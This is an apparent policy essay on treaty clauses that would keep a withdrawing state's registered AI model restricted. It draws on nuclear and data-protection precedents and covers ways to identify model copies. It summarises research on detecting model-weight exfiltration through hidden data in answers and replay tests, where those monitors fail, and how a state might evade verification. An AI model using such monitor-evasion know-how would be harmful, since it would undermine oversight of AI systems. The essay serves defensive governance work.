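Goldschmidt proposes that the buyer sign the item-specific agreement before delivery. The agreement would have no practical effect unless comprehensive safeguards ended. Countries would not have to amend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the extra cost would be negligible.

He would start with the plants that enrich uranium or handle plutonium in bulk. Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands already had such plants under comprehensive safeguards, and the exporters among them could go first. The nuclear-weapon states would also put some of their own civilian plants under permanent safeguards.

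Goldschmidt argues that leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty is legal and may even be legitimate, whereas breaking an item-specific agreement would plainly be unlawful. A government willing to leave the treaty might break the agreement too, but the IAEA could then report the breach to the Security Council, and other states would have grounds for lasting sanctions. A government that wanted weapons without breaking the agreement would have to build new plants outside safeguards, which would give other states more time to respond.

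The legal part of this answer also applies to AI, but the part about time mostly doesn't. A new enrichment plant is a large construction project, whereas State A could repeat its training run within weeks unless the treaty had kept chips scarce.

Another objection is that a state with no plans to leave has little political reason to sign. Goldschmidt answers that nobody can guarantee what a country's government will want decades from now. He adds that if trusted countries sign first, others will find it harder to dismiss the rule as a double standard. It would also make sense for the states with the best AI models to register theirs first. But those states have the most to lose, whereas Germany would give up very little by promising not to use an enrichment plant for military purposes.

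Goldschmidt conceded in 2015 that his proposal had not caught on. That year 39 states, among them China, Russia and the United States, submitted *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) to the NPT Review Conference. They wanted a departing state's peaceful nuclear items to stay under safeguards, and suggested that the IAEA draw up a final inventory after a notice of withdrawal. Twelve states were still making similar requests in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022).

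Ford has several explanations for the lack of progress. Some governments, such as Iran's, want to keep the option of leaving. He thinks Russia and China are content to let withdrawal stay easy when it mainly troubles the United States. Many non-aligned states already consider the treaty unfair because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and they do not want to be locked in any further.

Ford also accepts that it seems somewhat unfair to change the terms of withdrawal after countries have ratified the treaty with a withdrawal clause in it. Drafters of an AI treaty can avoid this problem by including the restriction from the start, before any state has registered a model. If they leave it for a later amendment, the states that most need restricting will have a reason to block it.

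### Iran in late 2026

In 2015 Goldschmidt wrote that many experts considered Iran the country most likely to exploit the gap. Iranian politicians have talked much more openly about leaving the NPT since the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign in February 2026. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported one withdrawal bill in September. By October there were ten, according to a member of parliament quoted by the Iranian site Tabnak in *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*.

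*Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that on 1 November the foreign minister said Iran was still a member and was keeping its commitments. Later that month, the head of parliament's national security committee said that members would pass an urgent law as soon as the country's leaders decided to leave, according to *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The article added that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave. No formal notice had been reported by early December 2026, and one given then would not take effect until March 2027.

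Iran has meanwhile kept inspectors out without leaving the treaty. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial highly critical of the Iranian government, reports that the IAEA has had no access to the country's key nuclear sites since June 2025. The agency cannot verify what became of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium. The editorial says Iran had built up roughly 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

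A final inventory during the notice period may come too late, because if relations have already broken down, inspectors may have lost track of the material long before any notice arrives. When State A registers an AI model, the oversight body should therefore collect what it needs to recognise that model later, while State A still wants something from the other members.

### Personal data after a country or company leaves

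Personal data is more like an AI model than uranium is, because anyone who holds it can copy it. The EU restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the bloc unless the data will be properly protected there. When the United Kingdom left the EU, British organisations already held large amounts of personal data they had received under EU rules.

Article 71 of the UK-EU Withdrawal Agreement keeps EU data protection law in force in the United Kingdom for some personal data about people outside the country. It covers data that UK organisations processed under EU law before the transition period ended on 31 December 2020, and data they process later on the basis of the agreement.

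The rule is suspended for data that the European Commission has decided is adequately protected by British law. The Commission adopted such a decision in June 2021. If such a decision stops applying, the United Kingdom must protect the data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's.

The United Kingdom may thus write its own rules for new data but still has duties over the old data. A post-exit restriction would similarly separate State A's registered model from its new ones. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because a British retailer might hold a French customer's address from 2019 alongside another from 2022, and if the older rules applied, it would have to tell them apart.

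The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in use since July 2023, has a similar rule for companies. An American company joins by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that it will follow a set of privacy principles, and can then receive personal data from the EU more easily. If the company leaves, it must keep applying the principles to the data it received as a participant for as long as it holds it.

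A departing company must tell the department whether it will keep, return or delete the data. If it keeps the data, it must either confirm every year that it still follows the principles or protect the data by another approved method, such as a contract with EU-approved terms. Companies that the department removes for persistently breaking the rules must return or delete the data they received.

An AI treaty could borrow both the annual statement and the harsher treatment of states that leave after a violation. Each year, an official from State A would have to declare in writing that the state had not used its model. The declaration would not prove this, and it might later turn out to be false.

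Both rules also depend on pressure that continues after exit. An American company that leaves the framework is still subject to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against it for breaking its promises. British businesses still want data from Europe, and the European Commission can withdraw its adequacy decision. State A would have no regulator above it, so the other members would need to keep supplying something it valued, such as chips or safety research, and be ready to stop.

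### How model weights compare

| | Nuclear material | Personal data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight and composition, with some measurement error | Mostly from the holder's own records | They can record the registered file, but not count hidden copies |
| Can the holder copy it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the holder return it? | Yes, and it then no longer has it | Only if it also deletes its own copies | Only if it also deletes its own copies |
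| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a reactor | No, but it goes out of date | No, but better models overtake it |
| Can anyone recognise it in what the holder makes from it? | Usually, if inspectors have watched the plant | Sometimes, unless the holder has removed the identifying details | Sometimes, by testing the new model |

Returning nuclear material works because a country that ships its uranium abroad can no longer enrich it. State A, however, could hand its 1,000 GB model file to the treaty body and keep a copy. Deletion has the same weakness, because inspectors can watch an official erase a file without knowing whether other copies remain.

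Most of the conditions that end INFCIRC/66 safeguards therefore have no good equivalent for models. State A cannot use up or dilute its model, and nobody could confirm that the model had become irrecoverable. The remaining test is whether the item still has any relevant use. Under that test, a restriction could end once anyone could download an equally capable model, because State A would then gain very little from using the old one freely. This would be fairer than a fixed term if AI advanced faster or slower than the negotiators expected, but the parties would need to agree on how to measure capability.

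Recognizing a restricted model is also harder than the nuclear rules make it look. Inspectors can claim the plutonium from a safeguarded reactor because they know what fuel went in and when the operators removed it. Regulators who trace personal data into an AI system usually rely on records too. In 2021, after investigating the photo-app company Everalbum, the Federal Trade Commission made it delete the face-recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. Once State A has left the treaty and the inspectors have left the country, there may be no such records, and investigators would have to work backwards from the finished model.

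## Which models and which uses a clause would cover

A survival clause for AI has to specify which models it covers and which acts it forbids. Existing draft treaties help with only part of this, because they mostly regulate training while a state is a member. A survival clause applies after the state leaves and covers finished models, some of which State A may have trained before it joined, trained on rented chips abroad, or obtained from someone else.

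### What existing drafts restrict

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (November 2025; conference version July 2026) sets rules for training runs according to how much computation they use. Article IV bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. A state must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts, hand over the training code and give the treaty body's staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and the treaty body can ask for copies of the model, including the final one. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't have to be reported. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach that threshold.

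State A's run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP is in the reported range, at 80% of the level where the ban begins. Inspectors therefore approved its model in advance.

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, but feasible to stop them from modifying the models heavily. Their draft counts any further training of an older model as "post-training" and caps each such run at 10^23 FLOP.

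An earlier draft is stricter about use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP. It has no exception for existing systems, so a government that held one when the treaty took effect would have to give it up. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, the range that includes State A's model, states would have to regulate both developers and users.

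The two drafts also count operations differently. Scher and colleagues use the number of operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If State A had trained with 32-bit numbers, and each 32-bit operation counted as two 16-bit ones, its run would total 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and be illegal. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no conversion, so a developer that used 16-bit numbers could argue that its run did not count. A survival clause that adopts an existing threshold should also adopt a counting rule.

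Neither draft lists models that stay restricted after a state leaves. Miotti's draft lets a state withdraw on six months' notice and keeps no duties in force afterward. The withdrawal article in the draft by Scher and colleagues mainly covers removing chips, but it also has the departing state help certify that it cannot deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds". State A's model is above one of those thresholds and below another.

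Other proposals would allow far larger models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Among those that set a strict limit, the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the highest limit, State A could lawfully have trained a model with over 1,000 times as much computation, and would keep that model after leaving.

### Four links between a model and membership

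A clause could connect a model to State A's membership in four ways:

- **Date:** State A trained the model while it was a party.
- **Place:** someone trained the model on State A's territory.
- **Nationality:** the developer is a company or agency of State A.
- **Help:** the developer used something the treaty provided, such as chips, data or permission for the run.

Neither place nor nationality can work as the only link. State A had territory and companies before it joined and will still have them after it leaves, so either link would cover every model it ever produces, including the new models that a departing state is supposed to be free to train. The table shows how each link applies to six difficult cases.

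| Case | Date | Place | Nationality | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training run continues past the exit date | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only for help before exit |
| State A's developer rents a data centre in State B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if only members could rent the chips |
| The developer moves abroad after training | Yes | Yes | Depends on when one checks | Yes, if it had help |
| State A trains a pre-treaty model further | Only the new version | Yes | Yes | Only the further training |
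| State A holds a copy of State B's model | No | No | No | Only if membership gave it access |
| A capable model used less than 10^22 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

### Where the links break down

Suppose State A starts a second run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP ten days before its exit takes effect. On 1,000 chips the run takes about 23 days, so State A has done roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the exit date. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as they train. The simplest rule would cover the last checkpoint before exit if its training had already used more than 10^22 FLOP, which these chips would reach in about seven hours. State A could throw that checkpoint away and start again the morning after exit, losing ten days of training. That seems acceptable, since the clause is not meant to stop new training, but the rule would have little effect on a state with plenty of chips.

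A developer in State A could rent a data centre in State B, train a model there and copy the weights home. A clause based on the place of training would then put the restriction on State B, which may no longer hold a copy. Scher and colleagues address a similar problem with banned research, where a company in one country could hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They would make each state responsible for the part under its jurisdiction. Both states should have to make sure that the training run is on the register, and after a state leaves the treaty, any state that holds the weights should have to restrict the model.

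A developer that relocates is harder to deal with, because a company can easily change its nationality by incorporating elsewhere or selling the model to a foreign subsidiary. Drafters could fix the developer's nationality at the date of training, but this would not bind a country that has not accepted the treaty. If the developer is moving to such a country, the clause has to apply before the weights leave. Moving them abroad should therefore count as sharing, even if the company sends them only to its own new office.

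Rules based on nationality can also affect more people than intended. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 opinion piece in Persuasion, says that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and that this forced the company to disable both.

Any of the links gives an awkward result when a member trains an older model further. Suppose State A trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP before the treaty existed, then updated it with 5 × 10^22 FLOP as a member. The update accounts for 1% of the total. Restricting the original because of the update would be unfair, so the clause should cover only the updated version. But State A could repeat the update on the original after leaving, which would occupy its 1,000 chips for about a day and a half. To restrict such a model usefully, the other members would have to get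 State A to register the original when it joins, presumably in return for something.

State A might also hold a model that another member, State B, trained. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party can access models it did not train only if the owner allows it, so State A's copy would be either licensed or stolen. The links based on date, place and nationality do not cover such a model, because State B did the training. The clause can cover it by including every model on the treaty's register at the date of exit, whichever member registered it. It should exclude models that others register later, because State A would have had no chance to see or dispute those entries.

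### Small models that are still capable

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP is never registered, however closely it is linked to State A's membership. This matters because the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 13 over the 28 months between State A's registration and its exit. A run just under the reporting threshold on the day of exit could then produce a model as good as one that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP at registration. The draft restricts research on better training methods to slow this trend, but Scher and colleagues do not assume that the restrictions can stop it completely.

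Developers can also deliberately keep their training totals low. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for getting the abilities of a leading model from a training run below the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge a trained model and continue training from there. It can also let the finished model do much more computation for each answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

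Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but inspectors would have to find much smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. State A's entire run used 1,000 chips. Inspectors might have to rely on what developers report, as is already the case under national rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to check whether developers report their computation accurately.

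The alternative is to test what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability, but their draft uses computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. This objection to capability limits is much weaker for a post-exit clause, because the models it covers already exist. The treaty body could test each registered model, as Article XIII of their draft already allows, and keep restricting only those whose capabilities exceed a set level.

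In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI*. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One possible measure is perplexity, which OpenAI would use alongside other evaluations to compare models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that always assigns a probability of one in four to the piece that actually comes next has a perplexity of 4.

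The treaty body could calculate perplexity from the registered weights without knowing how State A had trained the model. But models divide text into tokens in different ways, so the testers would need a common unit to compare scores. Fine-tuning a model to hold conversations can also worsen its score without making it less useful. And a state that expects to leave has a reason to submit a version that performs badly. I would not trust any single score to decide whether a clause applies.

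### Deploying, sharing and further training

The word "deployment" may not cover a government's own use of a model. Under the EU's AI Act, many duties begin when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" does not obviously include giving a company's own staff access, though it arguably could. Other laws are broader. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that several legal frameworks expressly cover an organisation's "internal use" or "own use", and many define deployment simply as using a system.

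A survival clause should define deployment as running the model's weights to produce answers or actions, for anyone and for any purpose. A single query by an intelligence analyst would then count as deployment, as would a public chatbot. *Beyond Training* finds that every existing threshold regime bases its duties on training computation and none attaches a duty to running a model, so drafters have little to copy for this part of the clause.

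A ban on internal use would still serve a purpose even if outsiders had no way to see a breach. Governments that obey the law would have to tell their own staff to stop, and a breach revealed by a whistleblower would be a clear violation. A clause that covered only public services would also leave out military use.

If the clause banned all use of the model, hospitals and tax offices in State A that may have relied on it for two years would lose it on the day of exit. The register could list civilian uses that may continue, with a limit on their scale, but once inspectors had left the country, they would find it hard to tell those uses from others. State A could instead access the model through a data centre in a remaining member state, which would run it for the listed uses and keep the monitoring in place.

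Sharing means giving the weights, or enough of them to rebuild the model, to anyone who did not lawfully hold them at the date of exit. It includes publishing or selling the weights, lending them to an ally and transferring them to a foreign office, as described above. Selling the model's answers over the internet is deployment, because the customer never receives the weights.

Article II of the draft by Scher and colleagues is a good starting point for defining further training. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Prompting falls outside this definition because it doesn't change the parameters, but it would still count as deployment.

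The draft's thresholds are much less suitable than its definition. State A could fine-tune its model on 100 million tokens more than 300 times before it reached the 10^22 FLOP at which reporting begins. The cap on post-training also applies to each run separately, and the draft has no express rule for adding successive runs together. Inspectors can refuse larger runs while State A is a member, but nobody can after it leaves, so the clause should forbid any further training without permission. The rules on modified versions should cover whether the resulting file is still a covered model.

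Miotti's draft adds possession to the list of banned acts. This would make a breach easier to prove, since investigators would need only to find a copy, not show that anyone had used it. However, it would also require deletion, which nobody could confirm.

### Release and theft

If State A's government publishes the weights, it has plainly broken a duty not to share them. The clause can also cover releases by private developers if it uses wording like that in Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires a state to "not permit" a banned training run by any entity within its jurisdiction. That wording would not cover theft, because nobody in State A permitted it.

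Holding State A liable for every theft would be harsh, because the thief might be a foreign intelligence service, perhaps one working for a remaining member. But if State A were liable only when others could prove carelessness, it could give the weights to an ally and claim they were stolen. A reasonable middle course is to set a security standard, require State A to report any theft promptly, and presume it in breach unless it can show from its access records that it met the standard.

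The clause must also cover leaks. Once anyone can download the model, a restriction on State A alone achieves very little and looks unfair. But if every leak ended the restriction, State A could free itself by arranging one. A leak should therefore end the restriction only if State A shows that it was not responsible.

### Why restrict these models at all

Two arguments support restricting a model after exit, and they cover different models. The first is that a state should not keep what it gained from membership. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a major benefit of membership is access to AI chips, since sales to members are presumed acceptable and sales to anyone else are presumed refused. They apply similar reasoning to chip factories, because they are concerned that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Transfers of chipmaking equipment therefore need the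 consent of an executive council, initially the United States and China, which must consider the risk that the buyer will withdraw.

The argument works well for a model that State A copied from State B or trained on chips it could buy only as a member, but badly for a home-grown model. A country with its own chips, data and engineers could say that the treaty gave it nothing except relief from penalties the treaty itself created, and that it would have trained a larger model without the treaty. A state could raise the same objection about nuclear material it produced at home.

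The remedy, restricting the model, also doesn't match the benefit. If the problem is that State A kept 1,000 chips' worth of help, it could offer to pay for that help and keep full use of the model. The other members would probably refuse, which suggests that repayment is not their main concern.

The other argument is that the model is dangerous regardless of who made it. This avoids any dispute over who paid for the chips, but it also applies to models that have nothing to do with State A's membership. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly six times as much as State A's model. If danger is the reason for the restriction, it is hard to see why State A may download and freely use that model but may not use its own weaker one.

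State A's model might not be weaker. If its engineers trained it two years after gpt-oss-120B came out, and training methods had kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the run would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP with the older model's methods. But the draft is supposed to prevent most of that improvement. Scher and colleagues also chose 10^24 FLOP as the cap because they expect models below it not to be dangerous with the algorithms of mid-2025. Under their draft, the danger argument applies mainly if the limits on research have failed, State A trained above the cap in secret, or the treaty body authorised a larger run as an exception. It would apply much more widely under a treaty with a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

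The other members' permission is a better basis for the clause than either argument alone. Every registered model needed their approval, and they gave it on the understanding that State A would accept limits on the result. This holds even if State A used only its own chips. It also explains why the clause can exclude models that State A trained before joining or downloaded from the internet. Danger still matters to how long the restriction should last, because there is no point in enforcing it once everyone has more capable models.

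### An illustrative clause

The following text is an illustration and does not come from any treaty or published draft. It would accompany provisions that keep inspection and dispute settlement in force after a state leaves the treaty.

> 1. This Article covers any model that a Party had registered by the date of exit, and any model that the withdrawing State should have registered by then. These include the last checkpoint of an unfinished training run above 10^22 FLOP.
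>
> 2. For five years after exit, the withdrawing State shall not do any of the following with a covered model, or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so:
> (a) run it, including for internal or military purposes, except for civilian uses listed in the register;
> (b) give its weights to anyone who did not lawfully hold them at the date of exit, or move them abroad;
> (c) train it further by any amount.
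>
> 3. The withdrawing State shall protect the weights to the agreed security standard and report any theft within 72 hours. A theft counts as a breach of paragraph 2(b) unless the State shows that it met the standard.
>
> 4. The restriction ends early if the treaty body finds that an equally capable model is freely available, unless the withdrawing State was responsible for its release.
>
> 5. This Article does not restrict a model that the State trains from the beginning after exit.

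State A's registered model clearly falls under paragraph 1 and stays restricted for five years, unless paragraph 4 applies first. A hospital service on the register can continue, but State A is in breach if an army unit starts using the same model or if the model is fine-tuned on 100 million tokens. If the developer moves to a country outside the treaty and takes the weights, State A has broken paragraph 2(b) by letting the weights leave.

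The clause covers State A's unfinished training run up to the last checkpoint before exit. State A may start again from random weights the next day, with the same data and the same 1,000 chips, and use the new model as it likes 23 days later. It may also keep a model it trained with 9 × 10^21 FLOP during its last week as a member, even if that model turns out to be the more useful of the two.

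## Identifying registered models and tracking their copies

A survival clause that covers every registered model is useful only if investigators can show that a model they find, in a file or behind an online service, is a registered one. Unmodified copies are the easiest to identify, and the evidence can be close to conclusive. Once State A has changed the weights, investigators need statistical tests of whether they descend from a registered model's weights, and these tests are less certain.

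### Hashes and exact copies

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the string has 64 characters however large the file is. The same contents always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3.

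A hash is almost ideal for investigators who find a 1,000 GB file under an unfamiliar name. A computer that reads 1 GB per second can hash the file in about 17 minutes. If the result matches the hash in the register, the file is State A's model, because the chance that an unrelated file would match is about 1 in 10^77. State A can also publish the hash safely, since nobody can reconstruct a trillion weights from 64 characters.

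A mismatch, however, proves almost nothing, because changing the last digit of one weight gives a completely different hash, as does saving the same weights in another format. Renaming the file does not change the hash. The register can allow for new formats by listing a separate hash for each block of weights, in an agreed order and number format, but it cannot allow for changed weights.

### What a register entry needs

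*AI Model Registries* (2024) argues that a register would let governments identify which models a rule applies to. The EU already asks developers for some of the information a register entry would need. Its *model documentation form gpai* has a field for any available evidence of a model's origin, such as a secure hash of a file the developer distributes or the web address of a service. The form is part of a code of practice whose transparency chapter dates from July 2025 (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025).

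A web address is of little use once the developer has moved the model, so a treaty would need a fuller entry:

| Entry | Use after exit |
|---|---|
| Hash of each block of weights | Identifies an exact copy |
| Architecture, including the number and size of the layers | Quickly rules out most unrelated files |
| Training computation | Settles which threshold applied |
| Storage sites and permitted copies | Gives a search its starting point |
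| Recorded answers to set questions | Allows comparison with an online service |
| Reference copy, or part of one | Allows comparison with changed weights, and new questions |

Scher and colleagues' draft includes a similar register for chips. Members list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every large cluster, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. These rules would suit storage sites but not individual copies. If State A serves its model on 1,000 chips and each running copy occupies 16 of them, about 62 copies are in memory at once, and the number changes whenever a server restarts. It would be simpler to register the sites and clusters that may hold the weights, and to treat a copy anywhere else as a violation.

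The entry also has to describe the right model. State A could train a strong model, register a weaker one and keep the strong one for use after exit. To guard against this, the treaty body can ask for checkpoints and rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the declared data and code turn one checkpoint into roughly the next. On 16 chips, rerunning a thousandth of State A's training would take about a day and a half. Baker, Kulp and colleagues discuss such partial reruns in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), but warn that researchers still need ways to detect data and code designed to fool these checks.

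Inspectors should hash the model's file, load that same file, record the model's answers to their questions and sign the results, all in one session. Otherwise, the hash and the answers may come from different models.

### A deposited copy or comparison on site

The hardest decision about the register is whether the treaty body should keep a copy of the weights. Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the body request checkpoints, including the final model, but forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the training facility. The two rules are compatible if State A, rather than an inspector, sends the checkpoints to the body.

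Article X requires the treaty body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China without filtering it. If weights count as information, the body would have to send State A's deposited model to the two countries best able to use it, even though Article XIII lets an owner refuse other parties access. Most states would not consider depositing weights unless drafters exempted them from Article X.

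Even with that exemption, the treaty body would hold the best models of many countries in one place, and foreign intelligence services would try hard to steal them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a five-level security scale on which only the top level could plausibly stop most high-priority operations by the most capable attackers. A theft could not be undone, and the thief might be a state that had never joined the treaty. But some of this risk exists even without a deposit, because Article XIII already lets the treaty body's officials test members' models at the body's own facilities.

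If inspectors compare models only on site, the weights never leave State A, but the comparisons end when State A stops admitting inspectors. Investigators who found a suspicious file a year later would have only the hash and the recorded answers. These are enough to identify an unmodified copy, so reference weights matter mainly when State A has changed the model.

The treaty body could therefore ask for part of the weights. One percent of State A's model, taken from several layers, would be about 10 GB. Nobody could run the model from this sample, but investigators could compare it number by number with the same part of a suspect file. This seems the best compromise for most registered models, since someone who stole the sample would gain very little.

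A full copy of the model could sit in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to guard. The treaty body would supply and operate the machines. State A would control what left the building, so that only a short result such as "match" or "no match" got out. Baker and colleagues intend the cluster for checking states' declarations while an agreement is working. For the cluster to be used after State A left the treaty, it would have to be in a third country, and State A would have to promise in advance not to remove the copy.

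State A would find a deposit easiest to accept late, when the model was out of date, but cooperation may have broken down by then, as it has with Iran.

### Tracking copies while the state is a member

Much of the tracking is ordinary computer security. State A would encrypt the stored weights, let only named staff open them, and record every access in a log that nobody could edit without leaving a trace. The log would have to record even brief access, because someone with a 10-gigabit connection can copy all the weights in about 13 minutes.

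Signed reports from the chips could show which model is running. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can sign messages with a secret key inside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe signed certificates confirming that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. If each certificate included the model's hash from the register, inspectors could check which model was in use without seeing its weights.

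They doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies. Some hardware flaws can't be fixed with software, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors can rely less on State A's chips if they repeat some of its work themselves. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. State A would record each question, seed and answer. Inspectors would then run the registered model on a computer they trusted, with the same question and seed, and check whether it produced the same tokens.

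Rinberg and colleagues developed a version of this check to catch hacked servers that hide pieces of a model's weights in ordinary answers. They tested it on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the check cut the information a thief could smuggle out to less than 0.5%. They estimate that a 1,000 GB model like State A's would take over 200 days to leak instead of about one. They report a false-alarm rate below 1% in one place and of 0.01% in another, a discrepancy that could greatly change how many false alarms someone would have to investigate.

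Replay can also expose a server that is running the wrong model. Rinberg and colleagues cite a related test that could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

The main difficulty is that honest answers don't always repeat exactly. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on which of four models produced them. An alarm based on the per-token rule from the earlier paper went off on nearly every stream of honest traffic and missed a basic attack completely.

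Their own test adds up evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by:

factor = 1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The term q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 200.

With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one multiplies it by 0.8. If an honest server gives suspicious answers 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. If half the answers were suspicious, the score would typically pass 200 after about 13 answers in total. The full test averages seven such scores, each using a different definition of "suspicious".

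On all four models, the test caught every simulated stream from the basic attacker, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It gave no false alarms, though it was designed to allow a rate of up to 1%. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers built the 1,000 streams per model by resampling a smaller set of answers. The test also missed some slower leaks by better-informed attackers.

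A mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer would make replay unnecessary. But Rinberg and colleagues report that such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of Meta's LLaMA 2. At 200 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take more than a day.

All these checks apply only to computers that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues calls for monitoring clusters larger than 16 H100s, but State A's 1,000 GB model would just fit on 16 of these chips, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total. A ministry could run a private copy on about $500,000 worth of chips, and no inspector would have a routine reason to visit. Chip monitoring is much better at detecting large-scale training than one extra copy in use.

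### What remains after exit

Logs, signed reports and replay all depend on State A's cooperation. A survival clause can keep the duty to cooperate in force, but if the government turns inspectors away, they lose all three methods immediately. Investigators would then depend on public AI services, leaked files, intelligence and whistleblowers.

A leaked file is the simplest case, because checking its hash against the registered hashes may identify the model within an hour. Intelligence agencies may learn that a defence ministry is running a large model without being able to show which one. An insider could help by writing down the model's 64-character hash, which is much easier than carrying 1,000 GB out of a guarded building.

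The registered hash would prove little, since anyone who had seen the register could copy it. Before exit, inspectors could combine the file with each of many secret phrases and record the resulting hashes. Years later, they could send one phrase to the insider, who would need access to the file to calculate the matching hash. A correct answer would show that State A still had the model. If the clause allows State A to keep a copy, the insider would also need evidence that someone was using it.

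Scher and colleagues propose that members offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, safe travel documents and confidential ways to report. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit a building the inspectors control, so that the employees' government could not tell who had talked. State A would presumably stop the visits when it left the treaty, but the remaining members could keep offering asylum. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes fairly ready for use, but are unsure how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and told each of them very little.

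### Recognising a model from its answers

If State A offers the model as a public service, investigators can query it as any customer could, to look for a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or answers that can be used to recognise it. Natural fingerprints arise unplanned during training. Developers can also implant one, much as they can add a watermark to a model's outputs.

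*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a simple test based on natural fingerprints. Investigators first collect one-token answers from a copy they trust. They then ask the service the same questions many times and compare how often each answer appears:

s = (1/L) × Σ JSD(reference answers, service's answers)

L is the number of questions. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, which is 0 when the answers have the same frequencies and 1 when they have nothing in common. The investigators declare a match if s is at or below a threshold they chose.

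Suppose the registered model, when asked to name a colour, answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%. A service that answers "blue" 68% of the time and "red" otherwise would score about 0.0003 on that question, while one that answers "blue" only 20% of the time would score 0.19. A single question is weak evidence, but combining the scores from hundreds of questions may be enough to tell the models apart.

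Recorded answers are enough for this test as long as investigators reuse their old questions. A reference copy of the model would let them write new questions, which would help if State A had seen the old ones.

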